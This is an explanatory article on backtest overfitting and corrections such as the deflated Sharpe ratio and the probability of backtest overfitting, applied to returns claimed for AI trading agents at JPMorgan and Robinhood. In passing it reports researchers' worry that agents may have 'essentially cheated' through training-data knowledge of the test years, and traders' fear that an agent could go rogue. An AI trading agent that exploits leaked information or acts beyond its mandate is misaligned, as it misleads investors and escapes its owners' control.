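# Backtest Overfitting and the Evaluation of AI Agents That Claim Real-World Returns

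## Backtests, Sharpe ratios and the returns claimed for AI agents

Backtest overfitting means choosing a trading strategy because it happens to fit the random ups and downs of past prices. Such a strategy looks profitable in a simulation on old data and then does worse when traded with real money. Overfitting is usually accidental. Computers make it easy to simulate thousands of strategies and keep the one with the best results. People in quantitative finance, the branch of investing that picks trades by statistical rules, have learned over decades how often that strategy does worse than its simulation, and they have developed statistical tests and accounting habits to catch the problem.

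The same problem now comes up in artificial intelligence. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can read news, operate software and place orders. Developers have turned them into agents, programs that run a model in a loop and carry out the actions it chooses. Some trade, and their developers publish the returns. Others do freelance jobs or run a simulated business, and their developers publish the dollars earned. In both cases a reader wants to know whether the agent would earn that much again, and the tests from finance were built to answer roughly that question.

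### Return, volatility and the Sharpe ratio

The return on an investment is its gain or loss as a share of its starting value. If $100 becomes $104, the return is 4%. Traders often quote small differences in basis points (bp), which are hundredths of a percentage point. This avoids ambiguity, because a 5% return that "rises by 1%" could end up at 5.05% or 6%, whereas one that rises by 100 bp ends up at 6%.

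Volatility measures how much returns vary. It is the standard deviation of returns measured over a regular interval, such as a day or a month. An investment that gains exactly 1% every month has zero volatility.

The Sharpe ratio puts the two together. The economist William Sharpe proposed it in the 1960s, and it remains the most common single score for a trading record:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free rate) ÷ volatility

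The risk-free rate is what an investor could earn without taking any real risk, usually by lending to the government for a few months. (Strictly, the volatility in the formula is that of the return above the risk-free rate. If the risk-free rate hardly moves, the two are the same.)

Suppose a strategy returns 3%, −1%, 2% and 0% in four successive months, while Treasury bills pay 0.3% a month. The average return is 1% a month, or 0.7 percentage points above the risk-free rate. The four returns differ from their average by 2, −2, 1 and −1 percentage points, and the squares of those differences add up to 10. Dividing by three (one less than the number of months) and taking the square root gives a volatility of about 1.83% a month. The monthly Sharpe ratio is therefore 0.7 ÷ 1.83, or about 0.38.

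Investors usually quote the ratio per year. Multiplying a monthly figure by the square root of 12, about 3.46, converts it to an annual one, which here gives 1.33. This works because over twelve months the average gain grows twelvefold, while volatility grows only by the square root of twelve, as long as each month's return is independent of the last, which is only roughly true of real returns. For daily figures the multiplier is the square root of 252, the approximate number of trading days in a year.

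An annualized Sharpe ratio of 1.33 would be excellent, since the US stock market's has been about 0.4 over the long run. But four months is far too little data to trust the 1.33.

The Sharpe ratio divides excess return by volatility because an investor can scale risk up or down by borrowing or holding cash. For example, if the risk-free rate is 4% a year, Fund A, which averages 10% with 12% volatility, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. Fund B averages only 7%, but with 5% volatility its ratio is 0.6. An investor who borrows at 4% to hold $2.40 of Fund B for every dollar of their own gets the same 12% volatility as Fund A and an average return of 11.2%. Fund B is therefore the better fund, at least for someone who can borrow at that rate. However, the ratio penalises sudden gains as much as sudden losses, and it can make a strategy look better than it is if the strategy earns small steady profits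 until a rare crash wipes them out.

A return also needs to be compared with a baseline. The standard one is buy-and-hold, which means buying the asset, or an index fund that owns the whole market, on the first day and then doing nothing. Anyone can do this at almost no cost and with almost no effort. An agent that earned 15% in a year when the market rose 20% therefore left its owner with less money than an index fund would have.

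### Backtests and new data

A backtest simulates how a trading strategy would have performed on past data. The researcher writes down a rule and picks a period of history. For each date in order, the simulation applies the rule to what a trader could have known by then, records the trades, and updates the value of an imaginary account. This produces a series of returns, from which the researcher can compute a Sharpe ratio.

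A mean-reversion strategy buys stocks after a sharp fall in the hope that they will bounce back. A researcher has to choose how far the stock must fall, over how many days, and when to sell. They might try many settings on prices from 2010 to 2019 and keep the most profitable. Those ten years are in-sample data, because the researcher used them to choose the strategy. If the researcher then runs the chosen settings once on prices from 2020 to 2025, those years are out-of-sample, because they played no part in the choice. The out-of-sample return is the one worth looking at. The test works only once, because a researcher who dislikes the result and changes the settings has turned the later years into in-sample data too.

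It is much harder to keep test data separate from training data for a language model. Even if the developer never looked at the test years, the model's training text may well describe them. *Assessing the Benefits of Optimized Agentic AI Systems for Asset Pricing*, a paper published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, argues that any historical backtest of such models uses future information, since their developers train them on all available data. The paper adds that prices change as investors adopt AI, so the patterns a system learned may fade.

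The cleanest way around the first difficulty is to test a model on outcomes that haven't happened yet. In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) had a language model rate the attractiveness of every stock in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, each day from April 2025. They collected each prediction before the outcome was known, so the model could not have memorized it. The drawback is that a year of evidence takes a year to gather, whereas a backtest can cover twenty years in an afternoon.

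### What a trading agent does in one cycle

Most LLM trading agents repeat the same short routine, perhaps once a day and perhaps every few minutes.

1. An ordinary computer program collects the material for a decision. This normally includes recent prices, the account's cash and current holdings, and some news.
2. The program puts the material into a prompt, along with instructions about the goal and the limits ("put no more than a tenth of the account into one stock"), and sends it to the language model.
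3. The model replies with orders, such as buying 50 shares of one company and selling all of another. The program checks that the account can afford them.
4. The orders go either to a simulator or to a real broker. The program then updates the record of cash and holdings, and the next cycle starts from there.

In many newer systems the model does more of the first step itself: it selects and requests data through software tools instead of receiving a fixed bundle. The retail broker Robinhood, for example, connects outside agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to other software. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the positions, balances, order history and watchlists in all of a customer's accounts, but can place trades only in one account that the customer sets aside for it.

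Simulated and real records diverge at the fourth step. A real buy order needs a seller, but a simulator fills the order at a price set by its designer's rule, often the last price in the data. The designer may or may not subtract a fee. If the simulator fills an order at $20.00 and the real order fills at $20.04, the difference is 20 basis points on that one trade.

The developer can also change nearly everything in the cycle after seeing the results, including the wording of the prompt, the news feed, the hour of the day and the model. A developer may test dozens of strategies this way without realizing it.

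### Trading returns and paid work

Developers and journalists make two rather different kinds of claim about money and AI agents, and the evidence for them differs too.

One kind of claim is a trading return, such as an agent turning $100,000 into $112,000. Luck affects this number directly, because prices move for reasons unrelated to the agent, and a careless agent can have a good year. The natural comparison is a buy-and-hold strategy.

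The other is money earned or saved on paid work. A benchmark might give an agent jobs that clients once paid known prices for, then add up the prices of those it completed to an acceptable standard. Or a company might report the wages it saved by handing a task to an agent. Market luck affects these figures much less, but they depend on who judged the work acceptable and on the cost of running the agent, checking the output and redoing the failures. An agent that "earned" $40,000 on a benchmark usually received no money. The figure is the total price of the work that passed a test, and a client might have refused some of it or paid less.

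### JPMorgan's backtest of July 2026

JPMorgan Chase's trading claim is a good example because the bank was careful about it. In July 2026 its strategists, led by Thomas Salopek, published results from the bank's first attempt to build an AI agent that recognises market regimes (periods when the economy behaves in a characteristic way). EMARKETER's *JPMorgan’s AI agents outperformed traditional investment portfolios in a simulation* describes agents built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic that sort conditions into "Goldilocks" (healthy growth with mild inflation), reflation (growth and prices both picking up), stagflation (weak growth with high inflation) and risk-off (investors moving to safe assets). The agents then decide how to split the money. According to 中财网's *摩根大通AI代理回测跑赢60/40组合* (2026), a short Chinese news item, they buy more stocks when growth is strong and more bonds when conditions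 worsen.

The strategists compared eight agents with a 60/40 portfolio (60% stocks, 40% bonds), which plays the same role here as buy-and-hold, and with the bank's existing model, which identifies regimes by fixed rules. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026) reported that all eight agents beat both. The best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than the 60/40 portfolio over twenty simulated years, with lower volatility, according to 李's *AI基金经理更厉害？* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

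An extra seventy basis points a year adds up. If the 60/40 portfolio returned 7% a year, $100 would grow to about $387 in twenty years, compared with about $441 at 7.7%. That difference is a great deal of money for a pension fund, and the annual gain is modest enough to be believable.

The bank still told readers not to take the result as proof that AI can consistently beat markets. Its strategists warned against uncritical trust in in-sample results, and said they were "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent". Their caution seems right, because the 0.7 points came from the best of eight agents, no agent had traded real money, and the models' training text presumably covers most of the twenty years in the test. Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, reported that the researchers could not rule out that the agents had "essentially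 cheated". The fact that all eight agents won adds limited reassurance, because one team built them on models from two companies and ran them over the same twenty years. They are likely to share mistakes, as well as any information about how those years turned out.

### Agents in retail accounts

JPMorgan's agents ran only in a simulation, but ordinary investors can already let an agent trade for them. On 27 May 2026, Robinhood (2026) announced in *Robinhood is Now Open to Agents* that customers could connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account, at first for shares only. One of its examples was an active trader who backtests a mean-reversion strategy and then deploys it to trade automatically. The example included no out-of-sample test between the backtest and deployment.

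In September the company announced Robinhood Agents, which live inside its app and need no technical setup. The customer names the agent, picks a model and types instructions in plain English. Roberts (2026) wrote in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that all of the firm's roughly 29 million customers would have access from that week, with a choice of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In its own announcement, the company said only that eligible US customers would get the product "soon". The customer approves each trade by default but can switch that off. A planned feature called Loops would let an agent repeat a strategy around the clock.

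People are using the earlier version. *Robinhood Puts the Power of Hedge Funds in Every Trader's Pocket* (Robinhood, 2026) reports that by late September customers had opened more than 150,000 agentic accounts, and that agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day. The number of orders is probably far smaller, because an agent also uses a tool when it looks up a balance or a share price.

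Customers pay for the text the agents' models process, except with one cheaper OpenAI model that is free until the end of 2026. Extra data feeds cost $5 to $30 a month. Roberts notes that eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect their own agents.

Whether any of these agents beat the market is an open question. Mazzilli, in *What AI Trading Agents Are Up to on Robinhood*, called the size of the edge they give investors a key question for Robinhood's revenue. *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026), a column in Advisor Perspectives, begins by noting that most people who trade individual stocks lose money or do worse than the market. St. Clair (2026) reported in November, in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, that professional traders don't expect agents to replace them soon, partly because an agent might go rogue. Robinhood's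 terms leave the risk with the customer. Its *Put institutional power to work* warns that customers could lose their entire investment and states that the company does not supervise or audit the outside agents they connect. Customers therefore have to judge a strategy's past record themselves, although they are the least likely to have the tools to do it.

Five main problems can inflate such a record. The first is selection, where the developer tried many strategies or prompts and reported only the best. The simulation may also leave out the costs of trading and of running the model. Information from after the simulated date may have leaked into the agent's decisions. The return may come from market exposure, in which case anyone who held the same rising market would have done as well. Finally, the record may be too short to distinguish skill from luck. At least the first three problems can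 also affect claims about paid work.

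## How choosing the best of many trials inflates a result

In an old swindle, a man emails 10,240 people a forecast for next month's stock market, telling half that it will rise and half that it will fall. When the month ends, he drops everyone who got the wrong forecast, splits the rest in two and writes again. After ten months he has ten people left, who have seen him get ten forecasts right in a row. They can't tell that he is guessing, because they never hear about the other 10,230. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, compare this to a researcher who backtests many strategies and shows investors only the best.

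A researcher can do the same thing by accident. Every strategy, prompt, model or configuration whose result someone sees before choosing which one to report is a trial. Reporting the best of several trials as if it were the only one inflates the result, and this inflation is called selection bias. A few assumptions are enough to calculate its size.

### The best of N worthless strategies

A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio will almost never be exactly zero because prices fluctuate. Over y years, the uncertainty in the average yearly return is the yearly volatility divided by √y. The Sharpe ratio divides that return by volatility, so the standard deviation of the measured ratio is about 1/√y, or about 1 after one year and 2 after three months. After one year, roughly 16 out of every 100 strategies with no skill will show a Sharpe ratio above 1.

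Measuring returns more often doesn't reduce this inflation. For a strategy with no skill, a year of minute-by-minute returns is about as uninformative as a year of monthly ones, because the gain over the year depends only on the account's starting and ending balances.

Now suppose a researcher tries N such strategies and keeps the best. If the results are independent and follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Bailey and colleagues give this approximation for the expected value of the largest:

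Expected best of N ≈ (1 − γ) Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))

Here e is about 2.718 and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. Φ(x) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ gives the x for a given probability. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of draws fall below 2.33.

The first Φ⁻¹ term is the level that, on average, one draw in N exceeds, and the second is the level that one draw in 2.718 × N exceeds. For 100 trials, these levels are 2.33 and 2.68, and their weighted average, with weights of 0.423 and 0.577, is 2.53.

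The weights come from a theorem that the largest of many bell-curve draws, after a suitable shift and rescaling, follows the Gumbel distribution, which has mean γ. The shift is the first level (2.33) and the scale is the gap between the two levels (0.35), so the expected maximum is 2.33 + 0.577 × 0.35, which is 2.53 again.

Dividing this by √y gives an annualized Sharpe ratio. The table lists the average ratio for the best of N strategies with no skill.

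| Independent trials | 3 months of data | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |

Every number in the table is above the stock market's long-run 0.4, so each would look like a real discovery. The first few trials inflate the result most. Going from one trial to ten adds about 1.6 to the one-year figure, while going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about 0.7. A developer who reports three months of results and says "we only tried ten prompts" has done little to rule out luck.

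Longer track records reduce this inflation. Over the twenty simulated years of JPMorgan's test, the best of eight strategies with no skill would show a Sharpe ratio of only about 0.33. For a portfolio that mostly holds the market, that figure should be compared with the Sharpe ratio of its gains over the 60/40 portfolio, not of its total return. If JPMorgan tried only eight strategies, selection is probably a smaller concern in its test than the models' exposure to those years in training.

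### How much history a search uses up

The same formula can be turned around to ask how long a backtest must be before a given Sharpe ratio means anything. Set the expected best of N, divided by √y, equal to a target Sharpe ratio S, and solve for y:

Minimum backtest length in years ≈ (expected best of N ÷ S)²

With a target of 1, seven trials need 1.39² ≈ 1.9 years of data, and 45 trials need 2.24² ≈ 5.0 years. Halving the target to 0.5 quadruples the requirement, so 45 trials would need twenty years. Bailey and colleagues also offer an easily remembered but loose bound, 2 ln(N) ÷ S², which gives 7.6 years for 45 trials at a target of 1.

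"Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism" says that anyone who tries more than 45 strategies on five years of data is "almost guaranteed" to produce one with a backtested Sharpe ratio of 1 and no skill. This is a slight overstatement. With exactly 45 trials, the best result averages about 1, but the chance that it reaches 1 is about 44%. A single strategy with no skill would have a chance of about 1.3%, so running 45 trials makes a false discovery more than thirty times as likely. An agent that rewrites its own strategy could run that many in a morning.

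The authors call the minimum length a necessary but not sufficient condition, so passing it doesn't prove that a strategy is good. They also warn that the calculation treats the trials as independent, when real trials usually overlap. A rule that buys on the 11th trading day of each month and one that buys on the 12th will make nearly the same bets, so they count as fewer than two independent trials.

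One of their experiments gives a rough idea of how many independent trials a search through similar rules amounts to. They generated 1,000 days of random prices, about four years' worth, with no pattern in them. They then tested 8,800 monthly trading rules, varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss at which to sell and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. The formula predicts about 1.9 for 8,800 independent trials, and about 100 would be enough to produce 1.27. The estimate of 100 is very rough because it comes from one run on one random series, but counting every configuration as a full trial clearly overstates the inflation.

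A standard test put the probability that the best of 8,800 rules had a true Sharpe ratio below zero at less than 1%. The probability was that low because the test ignored the other 8,799 rules. The deflated Sharpe ratio, a later correction, adjusts for the number of trials and how much their results vary.

*Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) reports a similar search on another random series. The rule it found had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on the data used to choose it and −0.18 on the data that followed.

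Whether a negative result like that is typical depends on the series. When past performance doesn't affect future performance, the chosen strategy earns its true average afterwards, which is zero if it has no skill. In the 2014 paper's simulations of this case, the winners averaged about 1.7 in-sample and about zero out-of-sample. But when performance tends to return to a long-run level, a strategy that looked best because of a lucky stretch will on average do worse than the others afterwards. The paper concludes that a good backtest by someone who ignores overfitting is a sign of *negative* future results. The proof requires performance to revert in this way, though, and the record of real strategies is less bleak.

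### What happened to real strategies

The most direct evidence comes from Quantopian, a now-closed website where members of the public wrote and backtested trading algorithms. Its servers recorded how many backtests each author ran, a number outsiders almost never see. *All That Glitters Is Not Gold* (2016), by Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, studied 888 of these algorithms, each with at least six months of data from after its author finished it. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in the Sharpe ratio on the later data. The more backtests an author had run, the further the algorithm fell short of its backtest.

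The first finding is less damning than it sounds, because a Sharpe ratio measured over six months has a standard deviation of about 1.4 from luck alone. If the algorithms' true ratios varied with a standard deviation of 0.5, even someone who knew every true ratio exactly could explain only about a tenth of the variation in the six-month results. The second finding is harder to explain away, since short records make results noisy but don't make the shortfall grow with the number of backtests. Competition is also an unlikely cause, because rivals had no reason to target the most heavily tested algorithms. However, authors may have tinkered longest with their weakest ideas, which could produce the same pattern.

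Banks use backtests to sell strategies to professional investors. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2016), in *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*, compared the backtests of 215 strategies developed by global investment banks with their performance after launch. The strategies follow fixed rules to capture well-known patterns, such as the tendency of rising assets to keep rising. On average, the data covered 10.7 years of backtest and 4.6 years of live running. The median Sharpe ratio was 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 live, as LeCompte reports in *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*. Only 18 strategies did at least as well live as in their backtests. Sixty-five had a negative live Sharpe ratio, so most still earned something after launch, but much less than advertised.

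The expected-maximum formula gives a rough check on how much of this was overfitting. If the median product's true ratio was 0.31, luck must have added 0.89 to its backtest. Over 10.7 years, that is about what a bank would get by picking the best of 300 independent versions. A bank could easily test 300 versions of one product, but that seems like a lot for the median product, so other causes probably contributed.

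The 2008 crash explains little of the drop, although it falls inside some of the backtests and some of the live records. To reduce its influence, the researchers compared only the three years before launch with the three years after. MathInvestor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the median drop shrank from 72% to 62%, and that the same number of strategies had a negative live ratio.

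The best evidence for overfitting is that the most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest. Each additional rule or filter can be fitted to noise. Competition should, if anything, hurt simple strategies more, since rivals can copy them more easily. But LeCompte cautions that markets may also have adapted, and these figures can't separate that effect from overfitting.

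Results look worse once failed products are counted, because banks withdraw strategies that do badly. The Risk.net article *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace* reports that the Sharpe ratios of withdrawn strategies fell 90% after launch. Investors typically allow for a fall of 50%, which is too little on either set of figures.

*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) followed 1,726 rule-based strategies from ten institutions between 2009 and 2025, scaling each to a volatility of 10% a year. On average, they returned 4.1% a year in the twelve months before launch and 1.0% in the twelve months after, a fall in Sharpe ratio from 0.41 to 0.10.

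Liu then compared each strategy with the average of the others of its type. On this measure, a good backtest predicted almost nothing about a strategy's live performance. The backtests had mostly captured a good period for the whole type. Strategies launched after unusually strong runs for their type also did worst afterwards. Performance fell by more than four percentage points more for the fifth of strategies with the strongest conditions before launch than for the fifth with the weakest.

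That mostly reflects a change in the market rather than overfitted settings. Selection still plays a part, since banks seem to launch whichever type of strategy has recently done well, much as a developer might pick whichever model has just had a good quarter. The backtests also averaged nearly fourteen years, but Liu's main comparison uses only the last year before launch, so it could miss overfitting to the earlier years.

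Liu calls the decline a lower bound, partly because the data leave out strategies that banks tested but never launched. This seems doubtful, because a bank that launches the candidates with the best backtests picks the luckiest ones, and an average candidate's performance would probably fall by less.

Overfitting is easier to separate from competition in academic research, because a journal article has a known publication date. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2017) collected 97 company traits that earlier studies had found to predict stock returns, such as a recent rise in the share price. For each trait, they simulated buying the fifth of stocks it favoured and betting against the opposite fifth. They split the returns into three periods: the years the original study covered, the years between then and publication (nearly five on average),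 and the years after publication.

The average portfolio earned 0.58% a month during the original study's sample period, 0.40% between the end of that period and publication, and 0.26% after publication. After allowing for differences between the predictors, McLean and Pontiff estimate that returns were 26% lower before publication and 58% lower after it than in the original sample. Few investors could have known about a predictor before publication, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as the most that overfitting and similar biases could account for. These biases may account for less, since some traders read drafts. McLean and Pontiff attribute at least the other 32 percentage points to investors trading on the published result.

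Several findings support them. After publication, trading in the relevant stocks rose, and so did betting against the stocks predicted to do poorly. Returns after publication were lower for stocks that were cheap to trade, where competitors could most easily use the same strategy. The decline also remained after controlling for general trends over time.

The timing of the early decline is odd, however, because overfitting should show up in the first month of new data. The predictors did about as well in the first twelve months after the original sample as they had before, and declined only later. McLean and Pontiff warn that their estimates for such short periods are imprecise, but if the pattern is real, overfitting may explain even less than 26%.

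Liu cites a 2022 analysis of published strategies that disagrees with this split. It found a decline of about 43% and attributed most of it to overfitting. Both accounts could be partly right, since McLean and Pontiff also found that predictors with the highest original returns fell the most. Overfitting and competition would both produce this pattern, because the highest returns contain the most luck and attract the most money.

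## The deflated Sharpe ratio and other corrections for many trials

The best of the 8,800 random-price rules easily passed the standard test, the probabilistic Sharpe ratio (PSR) from Bailey and López de Prado's *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*. The PSR works for a single strategy chosen in advance. The best-known correction for many trials keeps the PSR formula and changes one input.

### The probabilistic Sharpe ratio

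The PSR is calculated from five numbers: the measured Sharpe ratio (SR), the threshold it should beat (SR*), the number of returns in the record (T), and the skewness (s) and kurtosis (k) of those returns. Both Sharpe ratios must use the same frequency as the returns, so daily returns need daily Sharpe ratios.

PSR(SR*) = Φ[ (SR − SR*) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − s × SR + (k − 1) × SR² ÷ 4) ]

The result lies between 0 and 1, and the usual pass mark is 0.95. The √(T − 1) factor gives a gap between SR and SR* more weight in a longer record. The denominator reflects how much the measured ratio would vary from one record to another. If returns are normally distributed, s is 0 and k is 3, so the denominator is almost exactly 1 for any realistic daily ratio.

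Skewness measures how lopsided the returns are. A strategy that earns small steady profits until a rare crash has negative skewness. If its record happens to contain few crashes, the average return will be too high and the volatility too low, and both errors raise the Sharpe ratio. Negative skewness therefore makes the ratio less reliable than it looks, and a negative s increases the denominator.

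Kurtosis measures how much of the variation in returns comes from extreme days. Higher kurtosis makes volatility harder to estimate. This difficulty matters little when the Sharpe ratio is close to zero, which is why the kurtosis term contains SR².

Both numbers come from the record itself, which is a weakness. Selling insurance against market crashes produces fairly symmetrical returns in years without a crash, so the formula applies almost no penalty when one is most needed.

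The formula also assumes that each day's return is independent of the last. If a fifth of each day's deviation from the average return carries over to the next day, the true uncertainty is about 22% larger than the formula gives. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) derives a version of the formula for returns that are both skewed and correlated over time.

### Raising the threshold

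After a search, zero is too low a threshold for the winner. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, replace it with the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless trials would reach on average:

DSR = PSR(SR₀), where SR₀ = √V × expected best of N

The expected best of N is the bell-curve figure from the earlier formula, which is 2.53 for 100 trials. V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, so √V is larger when the ratios are more spread out.

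In Bailey and López de Prado's example, a researcher tries 100 strategies and picks one with an annualized Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 daily returns, or five years of 250 trading days. The annualized Sharpe ratios have a variance of 0.5 across the trials, and the chosen strategy's returns have a skewness of −3 and a kurtosis of 10.

1. Convert to daily figures. The Sharpe ratio is 2.5 ÷ √250 = 0.158. The variance is 0.5 ÷ 250 = 0.002, and its square root is 0.0447.
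2. Find the threshold, which is 0.0447 × 2.53 = 0.113 a day, or 1.79 a year.
3. Work out the bottom of the fraction. The skewness term adds 3 × 0.158 = 0.474 to 1, and the kurtosis term adds 9 × 0.025 ÷ 4 = 0.056. The total is 1.531, and its square root is 1.237.
4. Combine them: (0.158 − 0.113) × √1,249 ÷ 1.237 = 1.28, and Φ(1.28) is 0.90.

The strategy therefore fails at the 0.95 level, as Salehipour (2015) noted in *New financial analysis tools at CARMA*. Against a threshold of zero, the same record scores above 0.9999, so nearly all the doubt comes from the search. The skew in returns matters less, since the DSR would still be only 0.94 if returns were normally distributed.

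With 46 trials and the same variance, the threshold falls to 1.59 and the DSR rises to about 0.95. A researcher who ran 100 trials but reported only 46 would pass instead of failing.

The table recalculates the example for other values of N and V.

| Trials (N) | V = 0.2 | V = 0.5 | V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 46 | over 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.48 |
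| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Doubling V from 0.5 to 1 raises the threshold more than running ten times as many trials, yet V gets much less attention. Luck alone would give a V of about 0.2 over five years, so a V of 0.5 suggests that the trials also differed in true quality. Because the formula attributes the whole spread to luck, one extremely good or bad trial can raise the threshold for all the others. For this reason, *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026), which applies the DSR to strategies found by language models, leaves out the strategies its researchers planted as demonstrations.

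The DSR is also easy to game. Suppose the researcher in the example adds 900 copies of an average trial. N rises to 1,000, but V drops to 0.05, and the yearly threshold falls from 1.79 to 0.73.

### Counting trials that overlap

To prevent this, N should be the effective number of independent trials. If the trials form groups of near-duplicates, a reasonable N is the number of groups, with V calculated from one representative of each. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) instead applies an eigenvalue method to the settings the researcher searched, which roughly counts how many separate directions the search explored.

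Trials can also overlap through shared luck. Suppose 100 prompts all read the same news, and the results of any two have a correlation of 0.5. Half of the variance in each result is then shared luck, which can't help one prompt beat another. On average, the best of the 100 will be about 1.8 standard deviations above zero, as it would be with about 16 independent trials, rather than the 2.5 expected from 100 independent trials. However, the measured V is already half as large because it excludes the shared luck. A researcher who also reduced N to 16 would correct for the same overlap twice and set the threshold too low.

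V is often hard to measure. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from language models, estimates it from only seven variants because the researchers couldn't rerun the rest. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had a ledger of 545 trials, but most had produced scores other than Sharpe ratios, so it used the variance that theory predicts for a record of that length. With only 139 days of data, this gave a threshold Sharpe ratio of 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year, and none of the strategies came close. When the trial history is incomplete, *QuantCortex* (2026), a system for auditing backtests, reports ordinary statistics and states that they are conditional on the strategies in the study.

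### What a DSR of 0.90 means

In the worked example, the 0.90 means that a strategy whose true yearly Sharpe ratio was exactly 1.79 would produce a record this good about 10% of the time. *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), an online tutorial, misreads this as a 10% chance that the strategy doesn't earn money. The probability that the strategy is worthless also depends on how common worthless strategies are among those tried. López de Prado and colleagues list this confusion among five common errors.

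A DSR near 0.5 is typical of pure noise. In *Backtesting and Validation*, an online teaching chapter, the best of 200 simulated strategies with no skill had a PSR of 0.988 against a benchmark Sharpe ratio of zero and a DSR of 0.493.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

*Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2013) describes a trade-off in testing the winner once on held-back data. If a researcher holds back half the data, the search may miss good strategies that had an unlucky first half, but if they hold back only a tenth, the final test is too short to tell good strategies from bad.

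Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, use every part of the record both to select a strategy and to test it. Their method, combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, requires the full return series of every trial but no assumption about how Sharpe ratios are distributed.

1. Put the returns in a table with one column per trial and one row per day.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal, consecutive blocks, usually 16.
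3. Treat half of the blocks as in-sample and the other half as out-of-sample.
4. Find the trial that did best in-sample, then rank it against all the others out-of-sample.
5. Repeat this for every way of choosing half the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.

The probability of backtest overfitting (PBO) is the share of these splits in which the in-sample winner ranks below the median trial out-of-sample.

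A small example needs only three strategies and four blocks. The method works with any measure of performance, so total return will do.

| Strategy | Block A | Block B | Block C | Block D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8% | 4% | −4% | −1% |
| Y | 1% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| Z | −2% | 0% | 4% | 2% |

X has the best total. If A and B are in-sample, X wins with 12% but comes last on C and D with −5%. If A and C are in-sample, X wins again and also comes first on B and D. There are six ways to choose two blocks, and the in-sample winner comes last out-of-sample in four of them, so the PBO is 67%.

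Bailey and colleagues applied the method to the 8,800 rules on random prices and got a PBO of 55%. They then added a real pattern to a second random series by raising returns slightly on five days at the start of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio was slightly higher, at 1.54 compared with 1.27 for the first series, but the PBO was only 13%, so the PBO distinguished the two searches far better.

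For strategies with no skill, the PBO should average about 50%, since the winner is as likely to land in the top half as the bottom half. Bailey and colleagues suggest rejecting anything above 5%, which is a strict threshold. In one of their simulations, 99 strategies had a Sharpe ratio of exactly zero over 1,000 days and one had a ratio of 2, which would be superb. The PBO was between 10% and 20%, so the search would fail the 5% rule even though it usually found that strategy.

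Their plots also show that the higher the winner's in-sample ratio, the lower its out-of-sample ratio. They take this as a sign that overfitting harms future performance, but part of the pattern is arithmetic. In the small example, X earned 7% in total, so whenever it wins, a better in-sample half means a worse out-of-sample half.

Leaving failed trials out of the table makes the PBO too low. The PBO can also be high when every trial is good, because the winner is then no better than the rest. Bailey and colleagues warn against using it to guide the search, since the strategy would then be overfitted to the PBO.

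Like the DSR, it can't detect wrong trading costs or information from the future, because those errors are already in the returns. It also can't detect faulty software. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) notes that a strategy can pass every such correction and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio in another backtesting program.

### Resampling the whole search

In 2000, the economist Halbert White published an earlier solution, the Reality Check. It compares every strategy with a benchmark such as buy-and-hold and gives the probability that the best of them would have beaten the benchmark by as much through luck.

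The researcher first records each strategy's average gain over the benchmark and notes the largest. They then build an artificial history by drawing blocks of days at random from the real one, with replacement. Every strategy gets the same days, which preserves the correlations between strategies, so the researcher doesn't need to estimate an effective N. The researcher then subtracts each strategy's real average gain from its artificial one, so that on average none of them beats the benchmark, and notes the largest adjusted gain. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of artificial histories in which the largest adjusted gain is at least as big as the largest real gain.

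The Reality Check centres every strategy on the benchmark, including those that clearly did much worse. Adding volatile, poor strategies therefore makes a good one harder to detect, because the poor ones sometimes come out on top by luck in the artificial histories. Peter Hansen addressed this weakness in 2005 with a test that leaves clearly inferior strategies below the benchmark. His test also divides each gain by its uncertainty, so that volatile strategies don't dominate the maximum. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* notes that the change in centring makes the test better at detecting real skill.

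Both tests need the returns of every strategy over the same days. Few published backtests come with that.

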